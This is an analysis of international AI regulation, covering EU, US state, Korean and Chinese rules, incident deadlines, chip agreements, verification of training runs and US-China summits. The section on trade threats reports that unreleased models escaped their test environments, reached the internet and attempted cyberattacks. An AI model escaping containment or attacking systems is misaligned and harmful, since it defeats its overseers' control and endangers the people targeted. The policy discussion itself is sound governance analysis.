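Developers can avoid a training licence more easily than a release licence by moving abroad. A developer that moves its training abroad escapes a rule on training, but it still needs a large data centre of controlled chips. Belfield suggests making access to those chips depend on compliance. A release licence covers anyone who sells in the country, wherever they trained the model. Neither licence covers foreign open-weight models that people download.

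### Rules already adopted

| Rule | In force | Which models or services | Main duties | Approval before release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, strictest model duties | August 2025 | More than 10²⁵ FLOP, by presumption | Notify, test, reduce risks, protect weights, report incidents | No |
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | More than 10²⁶ FLOP | Publish safety framework and model reports, report incidents | No |
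| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | More than 10²⁶ FLOP | Register, publish safety framework, report incidents | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027 | More than 10²⁶ FLOP | Similar, plus yearly independent audits from 2028 | No |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | January 2026 | At least 10²⁶ FLOP, plus other criteria | Assess and reduce risks, report results to the ministry | No |
| China's generative AI measures | August 2023 | Public services that can influence opinion | Security assessment and registration | Yes, in practice |

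The EU's duties apply to any company that puts a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based, and those based outside the EU must appoint a representative there. Once a developer knows that a model's training has passed or will pass 10²⁵ operations, it has two weeks to notify the European Commission. The developer may argue that the model poses no systemic risk, meaning large-scale harm that could spread across the EU. Publishing the weights does not exempt a model above the threshold.

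The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, and models already on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. In 2026 the EU postponed the rules for the act's own "high-risk" category, which will now apply from December 2027, or from August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The delay does not affect the duties for general-purpose models.

The European Commission cannot refuse permission in advance, but it can order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. It can also fine the company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $10 billion, the maximum fine would be $300 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

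The three American state laws are similar. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups them by their shared focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Their strictest requirements apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. New York's legislature originally passed a stronger bill, which would have barred the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor's amendments removed that ban and brought the law close to California's.

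China's system comes closest to a release licence, but it mainly examines the content a service produces for the public. The technical standard behind it requires a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. The service must give acceptable answers to at least 90 per cent of a sample, and refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions it ought to refuse. Most of the 31 listed risks concern political content, discrimination, privacy and commercial wrongdoing, so a model could pass and still be very good at attacking networks. The measures also do not cover services that a Chinese company offers only to users abroad.

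South Korea's act applies to foreign companies whose AI affects Korean users, and the larger ones must appoint a local representative. The act's maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing fines.

### One model under these laws

Suppose an American company with $800 million in revenue trains a model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations. On H100s at the 40 per cent utilisation assumed earlier, the training takes about 21 million chip-hours, which cost $63 million at $3 each.

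The model is at three times the EU's threshold, so the company has to notify the Commission, test the model for systemic risks, reduce them and protect the weights. The frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois require nothing, however well the model can hack, because it is at less than a third of their threshold. South Korea's special safety duties do not apply either. China would require an assessment only if the company offered the model to the public there. At the US federal level, the outcome depends on the classified cyber test, and taking part is officially voluntary.

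The company then trains the model for another 8 × 10²⁵ operations. California counts later training by the developer, so the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶ and the model becomes a frontier model. The company is subject to the full set of duties because of its revenue. The extra training may have changed the model's abilities a lot or very little.

Suppose a German firm now modifies the original version. Under the Commission's guidelines, the firm generally takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, which here means more than 10²⁵ operations. Removing a model's safeguards takes far less compute, so the guidelines don't cover the change that someone seeking to misuse the model is most likely to make.

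Ansari cites a proposal to raise the EU's threshold to 10²⁶. This would align it with the American and Korean laws, and exempt the original model from the only mandatory safety tests it faced.

### One incident, several deadlines

Incident reports let one government warn others before a misuser acts again, but only if the developer is required to report. Suppose that at noon on 1 March 2027, the developer of a model above every threshold discovers that somebody has stolen its weights.

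The EU's code of practice, which developers can sign to show they comply with the act, requires a first report within five days, by 6 March. California and New York do not yet require one, because under their laws a theft of weights counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it leads to death or injury. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* finds that a federal draft, unlike the state laws, does not require actual harm. The July version of the FRONTIER Act also counts any theft of weights.

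At noon on 10 March, attackers use the stolen model to disable a hospital group with sites in Germany and New York, and a patient dies. The developer learns of it at once.

| Rule | Time allowed | Latest first report |
|---|---|---|
| California, if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 11 March, noon |
| EU code, serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 12 March |
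| New York | 72 hours | 13 March, noon |
| EU code, death | 10 days | 20 March |
| California, otherwise | 15 days | 25 March |

A developer that has not signed the EU code must still report "without undue delay", but has no fixed deadline. Illinois also requires a report. The gap of several days between the shortest and longest deadlines matters less than the nine days before the attack, when the American state laws did not require a report of the theft even though criminals already had the model.

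Definitions can take years to settle. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, officials still had not agreed on what counts as a reportable incident. The developer of an open-weight model may also never hear of an attack that used the model.

### Three ways to align rules

States can adopt identical law, accept one another's tests or refer to the same technical standards.

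Identical laws are simplest for developers, who can then prepare one set of documents. The AI Act binds all 27 EU members directly, and New York came close to the same result by copying much of California's text. Congress could impose a single rule by overriding the states. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes one attempt. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes another, which would combine the override with a duty of care for AI companies. The three bills of late 2026 would leave stronger state laws in place. If identical laws set a bad threshold, it is wrong everywhere at once. The same text also does not guarantee the same enforcement, as the Greek spyware licences showed.

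Countries can accept one another's test results and still make their own decisions, as many already do for chemicals. Since 1981, members of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, have accepted one another's safety data if the laboratory followed agreed methods. A company tests a chemical once, and each country decides whether to allow it. Britain could similarly accept an American test of an AI model's cyber abilities and still set a stricter limit. California's law already has a small version of this, which lets the state's emergency services office accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule on incident reports.

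Acceptance works only if both sides trust the tests. A state that wants to attract developers might approve weak laboratories, and other states would then rely on their flawed results. The OECD system deals with this through laboratory inspections. AI testing has no comparable system yet, and to build one, governments would have to share details of dangerous AI abilities that they prefer to keep secret.

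Technical standards can specify how to count training compute, secure weights or run a particular test without settling how much risk a country should accept. They are useful even between rivals, but take a long time to write. Europe's standards bodies missed their 2025 deadline for the AI Act, which was a main reason the EU postponed its rules for high-risk systems. Company experts also do much of the drafting, which again raises the concern about capture.

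### What international bodies have delivered

The international network of AI safety institutes has done the most practical work on common tests. Ten members, including Britain, the EU, Japan, Kenya and the United States, launched it in November 2024. In a first trial, American, British and Singaporean testers examined the same Meta model and found that small differences in method could change the results. Later exercises covered more languages and AI agents. In December 2025 the group renamed itself the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name fits its role, because it does not approve models and its findings are not binding. The British and American assessment of Kimi K3 shows that two institutes can agree on a result within days of a model's launch but have no power over what the developer does next.

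The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. Signatories include Britain, Canada, the EU, Japan and the United States. The treaty requires governments to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when they or others use AI. It exempts national security activities and lets each state choose how to deal with private companies. It contains no compute threshold, model test or reporting deadline, so it does little to close the gaps that someone seeking to misuse AI would exploit.

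The OECD has run the G7's reporting framework for AI developers since February 2025. Companies answer the same questions about how they find and manage risks, which makes them easier to compare, and the OECD publishes the answers. It had 20 reports by September 2025. Taking part is voluntary, and nobody checks the answers against the companies' records.

Belfield proposes an international AI agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that would harmonise national rules and monitor compliance. Governments would have to admit inspectors to the data centres they consider most sensitive. He expects such institutions to take years or decades to build.

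### Do companies apply the strictest rule everywhere?

If companies follow the rules of the strictest large market everywhere they operate, governments have less need for formal agreements. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this behavior the "Brussels effect" in 2012. A company that cannot afford to lose European customers must meet EU rules, and if making two versions of a product costs more than making one, it meets those rules worldwide.

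Whether an AI developer applies one jurisdiction's rules everywhere probably depends on the duty. A developer trains one set of weights, keeps it on servers around the world and tests it before launch. Testing it only for Europeans would make no sense, and better protection of the weights benefits everybody. A regulator in Brazil can also read what California makes a company disclose. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) therefore expects California's choices in carrying out SB 53 to affect AI governance far outside the state. By contrast, a company can easily switch a feature off for European users or send incident reports only where it must.

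Companies have responded in both ways. Italy's privacy regulator acted against ChatGPT in March 2023, and OpenAI blocked Italian users for about four weeks. When it restored access, it added age checks for Italians and a form that let people across Europe object to the use of their data, so one of the changes applied beyond Italy, though not worldwide. In 2024 Meta withheld its multimodal (image and text) models from the EU, and Apple delayed its AI features there until 2025. Meta blamed unpredictable regulation and Apple blamed competition law, so neither case shows how companies respond to the AI Act's safety duties.

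The EU's code of practice is a closer test of the Brussels effect. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it in 2025, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The signatures are some support for the effect, but Anthropic and OpenAI had published safety frameworks in 2023, before the EU adopted the AI Act, and might have kept them without it.

Withholding a model protects Europeans only while its weights stay private. Meta's licence for its image-and-text models excludes people and companies based in the EU, but it is no more likely to deter criminals than Kimi K3's licence. People elsewhere can also use the models against European targets without breaking the licence's geographical terms.

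## Proposals to tie trade in AI to safety rules

Several proposals combine export controls, which restrict who may buy, with licensing, which restricts what developers may build or release. A state would get advanced chips, models or access to foreign markets only if it regulated AI to an agreed standard. This would give countries with weak rules a reason to tighten them. If a country refused, people seeking to misuse AI would find it harder to get the chips and models they need there.

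*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an international body that certifies whole states. Belfield proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement", under which countries that produce advanced chips would supply them only to states that regulate the most capable models. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Simon Goldstein and Salib, 2026) argues that the United States should be ready to restrict trade to get China to agree to a joint slowdown.

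| Proposal | Parties | Duty | What someone has to verify | Penalty for breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certification of states | Any state that wants to join | Regulate advanced AI to a minimum standard; restrict trade with uncertified states | Each state's laws and how well it enforces them | Loss of AI trade with members |
| Secure Chips Agreement | Chip-producing states and their customers | Regulate advanced AI; track chips; withhold them from states that do not comply | Where chips are, and whether buyers' regulators meet the standard | No new advanced chips |
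| Trade threat for a slowdown | The United States and China | Slow the development of advanced AI together | How much training each side does | Restricted trade |

### Certifying states instead of companies

In the 2023 proposal, an International AI Organization would write minimum standards with national regulators, then audit each state's laws and enforcement. Inspecting companies would remain the job of national regulators. American officials could therefore examine an American developer without showing foreign inspectors how it trains its models. Trager and colleagues suggest that a certified state could have to license three things:

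- models trained with more than a set amount of computation, for example 10²⁴ operations
- companies that use large amounts of computing power for training
- data centres above a certain size, for example 1,000 advanced chips, which could not serve unlicensed developers

The first figure is already out of date, since DeepSeek-V3 took more than three times that much computation in 2024.

Members would ban imports of products whose supply chains include AI from an uncertified state, and could also refuse to sell that state chips and models. A state might have to write these restrictions into its own law before it could get a certificate. Normally, a government that wants to punish a violator has to persuade others to give up trade. Under this rule, trade would stop automatically, and anyone who wanted an exception would have to argue for it. The drawback is that if one very large market left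 the arrangement, others might follow.

The import ban would be hard to enforce because a customs officer cannot tell whether an engineer used an uncertified model to design a car. Another state could also challenge it under world trade law, which allows restrictions that protect life or security, though a trade panel may consider whether a milder measure would have worked. A ban on online AI services from an uncertified state would be easier to enforce and defend than a ban on every product made using those services.

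### What three states would gain

Suppose, for illustration, that a hosting state earns $5 billion a year from its data centres, including $1 billion from customers who would leave if the state began to check them. A competent regulator costs $0.1 billion a year. Without certification, the state cannot buy new chips and most foreign customers leave, so its income falls to $1.5 billion a year.

| Hosting state's choice | Yearly income |
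|---|---|
| Join and comply | 5 − 1 − 0.1 = $3.9 billion |
| Join and cheat without detection | 5 − 0.1 = $4.9 billion |
| Lose certification, or never join | $1.5 billion |

Joining is clearly worthwhile. The state could then cheat by passing the required laws and not enforcing them. Cheating gains it $1 billion in a year without detection, but each year without certification costs it $2.4 billion. If the penalty lasts *n* years, cheating stops paying once the chance of detection exceeds 1 ÷ (1 + 2.4*n*), which is about 29 per cent for a one-year penalty and 12 per cent for a three-year one. Long penalties can therefore make up for weak audits, provided members impose them.

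A producer state, with its own chip factories and leading developers, loses some sales to non-members, but its developers no longer face competitors under weaker rules. It could cheat by enforcing the rules weakly on its own developers, and the other members would hesitate to cut off the country that makes their chips. This is the proposal's most serious weakness, because the penalty is least effective against the states whose developers can do the most damage.

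A state's incentive to join or stay in the system depends largely on whether it can get chips elsewhere. If a rival supplier could raise the hosting state's income outside the system from $1.5 billion to more than $3.9 billion, the state would do better to leave. China has its own chips and a large home market, so it has less reason to join than most. A poor country with few data centres would lose little computing income by staying out, but its exporters could lose foreign customers.

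### Aviation, shipping and money laundering

The idea of auditing states comes from other industries. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits how governments oversee their airlines, and the United States can bar airlines from a country that falls short. The International Maritime Organization similarly audits how governments oversee shipping, and ports can turn away or detain ships from countries that fall short. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) puts countries with weak controls on money laundering on a grey list or a black list, which makes foreign banks wary of them.

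Trager and colleagues cite two figures as evidence of success. Aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019, although passenger numbers grew many thousandfold. The share of countries that comply with FATF's recommendations rose from 36 per cent in 2012 to 76 per cent in 2022. But better aircraft explain much of the fall in accidents, and the compliance figure mostly reflects the laws countries have passed rather than how well they work. In 2022 FATF found that only 9 per cent of the countries it had assessed were effective at stopping criminals from hiding behind companies. The American limit on rented computing also relies on checking who owns a company.

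A good regulator can also make a disastrous decision. The US aviation regulator approved the Boeing 737 MAX, and many other countries relied on its approval. Two of the aircraft crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Governments could ground the remaining aircraft, but if a certified state wrongly approved an open-weight model, nobody could recall the copies.

Shipowners can choose which country registers a ship, and some choose one with weak rules. Some tankers carrying sanctioned oil change registration repeatedly or fly the flag of a country that never registered them. Port inspectors catch some of these ships because every ship has to dock somewhere, but an online AI service doesn't pass through a port where inspectors could check it.

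FATF's lists can harm a country's economy. Kida and Paetzold, in a 2021 working paper for the International Monetary Fund, estimated that grey-listing reduces capital inflows by an average of 7.6 per cent of GDP. But countries with serious failures can stay off the lists. Between 2007 and 2015, about €200 billion, much of it suspicious, flowed through the Estonian branch of Denmark's Danske Bank, and neither Estonia nor Denmark was on a list. FATF has also been cautious with powerful members. It suspended Russia in February 2023 but did not blacklist it, although Ukraine had asked it to.

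### The Secure Chips Agreement

Belfield models the Secure Chips Agreement on the Non-Proliferation Treaty because the treaty bars its members from exporting nuclear material to states without international safeguards. The agreement would need few active members at first, since the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea control most of the supply chain for advanced chips. They would sell large quantities of chips only to states that met the standards of an international AI agency.

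The penalty is loss of access to new generations of chips, which appear so quickly that a state without them falls behind within a few years. Nobody has to seize chips, and the state can regain access by complying. The agreement would not affect ordinary electronics, since advanced AI chips make up fewer than one in 400,000 chips.

Members would introduce checks in stages. They would first give each advanced chip an identity number and record every transfer in a registry. The registry could begin with reports from six companies, including Nvidia and TSMC. Auditors would then visit data centres at random, and the last recorded holder would be responsible for a missing chip. Chips made later might report their location, or stop working unless an authority kept renewing a digital permit.

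Random audits are good at detecting large diversions of chips. If smugglers have taken 1,000 of a country's 100,000 chips, a random check of 300 has a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). If they have taken only 100, the chance falls to 26 per cent. A developer training a leading model needs thousands of chips and would probably be caught, but 40 H100s are enough to run Kimi K3. The agreement is therefore much more effective against a secret training programme than against a criminal group with a downloaded model.

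Belfield's 2024 judgment that smuggling was relatively small now looks too optimistic, since one median estimate puts it at 140,000 chips for that year alone. A deeper objection is that the agreement would divide states into those that grant permission and those that must ask for it. Belfield expects large buyers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates to resent this if they lack effective rules of their own.

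The producers may also relax the rules for countries they favor. India never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty and has tested nuclear weapons, but in 2008 the main nuclear suppliers agreed to trade with it at the urging of the United States. In the debate about replacing the AI Diffusion Rule, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) similarly recommended keeping tiers of countries, giving better terms to partners such as India, Israel and Poland, and using chips as leverage. A state that gets chips for being a useful partner has less reason to regulate AI well, although giving it better terms may be sensible diplomacy.

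### Threatening trade to get a slowdown

By early October 2026 the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had called for slower development of the most advanced AI. According to Goldstein and Salib, the calls followed incidents in which unreleased models escaped their test environments, reached the internet and attempted cyberattacks. A slowdown by only one country would mostly help its rival. If the United States and China slowed equally, China would stay several months behind, and Goldstein and Salib think it will not accept a deal that keeps it behind permanently. They conclude that Washington must be able to make China worse off if it refuses.

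Suppose Beijing values a continued race at 5 and a joint slowdown at 4, so it refuses the slowdown. If Washington threatens to respond with trade restrictions that would lower Beijing's payoff by 2, the race is worth only 3 and the slowdown becomes the better choice. But the threat works only if Beijing believes that Washington will hold back the restrictions once Beijing agrees to slow down. If Beijing expects the restrictions either way, the race is worth 3 and the slowdown 2, so it will refuse again.

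Recent American policy makes that promise hard to believe. Washington has imposed, suspended and relaxed chip controls for reasons unrelated to AI safety, including tariffs and rare earths. For finished chips, the threat is also weaker than it looks, because Beijing has itself held back imports of H200s that the United States approved. Threatening to cut off chipmaking equipment and its servicing would probably have more effect, but would need Dutch and Japanese help.

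Rented computing could give Washington better leverage, because American cloud companies can cut off access within hours. The "transactional" policy in Rhodium Group's comparison would preserve that leverage.

*The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026) probably makes the best case against this approach. It argues that safety talks must stay separate from the economic contest, and that each side should first learn what the other fears and what it is doing about it. A social media account linked to Chinese state television has already warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China. A threat to restrict trade would seem to confirm this, and China could respond by restricting rare earth exports again. However, talks without pressure may produce only statements that either side can ignore without consequence.

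### How each side could check the other

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines how governments could find each other's AI chips, confirm that nobody is using them for a forbidden training run, and check that a safety test used the right model. Inspectors could start locating chips immediately by visiting data centres, counting the chips there and installing cameras. Remote checks of a chip's location would be less intrusive but need better protection against tampering.

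A data centre could show that it has not carried out a forbidden training run by accounting for its computing time. Suppose an agreement bans runs above 10²⁶ operations, which take about 70 million hours on H100s. A site with 20,000 of these chips has about 175 million chip-hours a year. If the operator proves how it used 105 million of them, the remaining 70 million are barely enough for one forbidden run. It therefore has to account for slightly more than 60 per cent of its chip-hours. A stricter limit of 10²⁵ operations would raise that share to 96 per cent and so require much more intrusive inspection.

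Inspectors could verify the records by repeating a sample of the work in a data centre that both governments trust, although none exists yet. Another method is to limit the connections between small groups of chips. BIS asked for comments on this idea in 2023. The chips could still run models that answer users' questions, but would be inefficient for large training runs.

A government that wanted to cheat could spread a training run over many small sites, so inspectors might have to monitor sites with only a few thousand chips. More efficient training methods would also reduce the computation it needs. Interviews and protection for whistleblowers would help detect cheating, because a large secret project needs many staff. Most of the technical methods that Scher and Thiergart examine need years of development, but they think verification is feasible even at short notice if governments allow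 enough physical access. Two governments that suspect each other of spying would find that access hard to grant.

### What Trump and Xi have agreed

Presidents Trump and Xi met three times in 2026, but none of their known agreements makes trade depend on safety rules. They built on a narrow precedent from November 2024, when Xi and President Biden agreed that a human, not AI, must control any decision to use a nuclear weapon, as China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026) recounts.

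The Beijing summit in May 2026 was mainly about trade. FDD's *The U.S.-China Superpower Stalemate* (2026) lists farm purchases, Boeing jets, and new boards for trade and investment as the summit's main results. Before the next summit, in September, the U.S. and Chinese governments said they would resume official talks on AI safety after a two-year halt. Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urged them to discuss slowing AI development, define their most urgent safety concerns, and share research. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the leaders agreed to set up a channel for AI safety and, according to the White House, to call the technology "super intelligence".

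The US and Chinese leaders went slightly further in Shenzhen on 19 November, when they agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety and to maintain the trade truce, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the next day that they had also agreed to keep humans involved in all military decisions that use AI. This second commitment is broader than the 2024 agreement but very hard to verify, because an inspector would have to see how an army makes its decisions.

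Export controls remained a separate dispute. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes the disagreement over AI chips as unresolved, and the United States published its rule on rented computing on the day of the meeting. Trump also told the Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed global AI regulation, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). A president who rejects global rules is unlikely to join a body that certifies states, though he might still accept a deal with China alone.

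The summits have at least created a place to start. Officials could use the safety channel to warn each other about stolen model weights or an attack by criminals, and neither government would have to slow AI development or admit inspectors to do so.

### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

China is offering technology to countries that join its own AI group. Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, with Shanghai as the suggested headquarters. In October 2026, China's commerce ministry promised easier technology exports to the organization's members in the draft that would put large AI models under export licensing.

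Like the Secure Chips Agreement, this gives members better access than outsiders. But the promise rewards membership, whereas Belfield would reward states that are verified to meet a safety standard. A member with weak rules could therefore benefit as much as a careful one.

The practical benefit may be small for now. The draft already gives automatic licences to developers that publish their weights and does not restrict online access, so easier exports would matter mainly for private copies of the largest closed models. China also has few advanced chips to offer, since Huawei has delayed foreign sales. But if Chinese production grows, a hosting state that fails an American-led audit could buy chips there instead. In the earlier example, that would raise the state's income outside the system and weaken the threat of losing certification.

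### States that did not write the rules

Most countries have no leading AI developer. Any of these plans could require them to pay for regulators, inspect data centres and refuse customers according to standards that a few rich states and their companies drafted. They might reasonably suspect that the standards protect those companies from competition. A state could also lose access to technology because of a US-China bargain it had no part in.

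To address the complaint about cost, the certification proposal would let countries share inspectors. A regulator with 20 specialists at $200,000 each costs $4 million a year, even if the country has only two large data centres. Ten such countries could share one international team for $400,000 each. In each country, the team would report to the national government, which would keep the power to punish companies. Aviation also provides a precedent for practical help. After a 2016 audit of Kyrgyzstan found a serious safety problem, experts from several countries went there to train its officials.

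Influence over the rules is harder to share. Trager and colleagues want the governing board to include states with and without leading developers, along with technical experts and civil society. They also consider reserving seats for the most advanced states, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does, because those states might otherwise refuse to join. A possible compromise would require any new standard to win a majority in each of the two groups of states. Neither group could then impose a duty on the other, but standards would change more slowly than the technology.

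Importing states could also ask for something in return for opening their data centres to inspection. Belfield thinks an international AI agency should spread the benefits of AI as well as monitor compliance, and describes French proposals for a €500 million fund for public-interest AI and a scheme to finance computing in developing countries. If each chip cost €30,000, the fund would buy about 17,000 H100s, roughly a fifth of the capacity of Huawei's Horinger site. That would be useful to researchers, but it is a modest reward for accepting inspection. Guaranteed access to chips and models would be worth more, especially if the supplier could withdraw it only after a published audit and an appeal.

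The need to move quickly also puts these states at a disadvantage. Trager and colleagues suggest that a small group of countries might have to start the system and admit others later, since a few allies can agree faster than the whole world. By the time most countries joined, the founders would have settled the main standards, and newcomers would have to accept them or lose trade.
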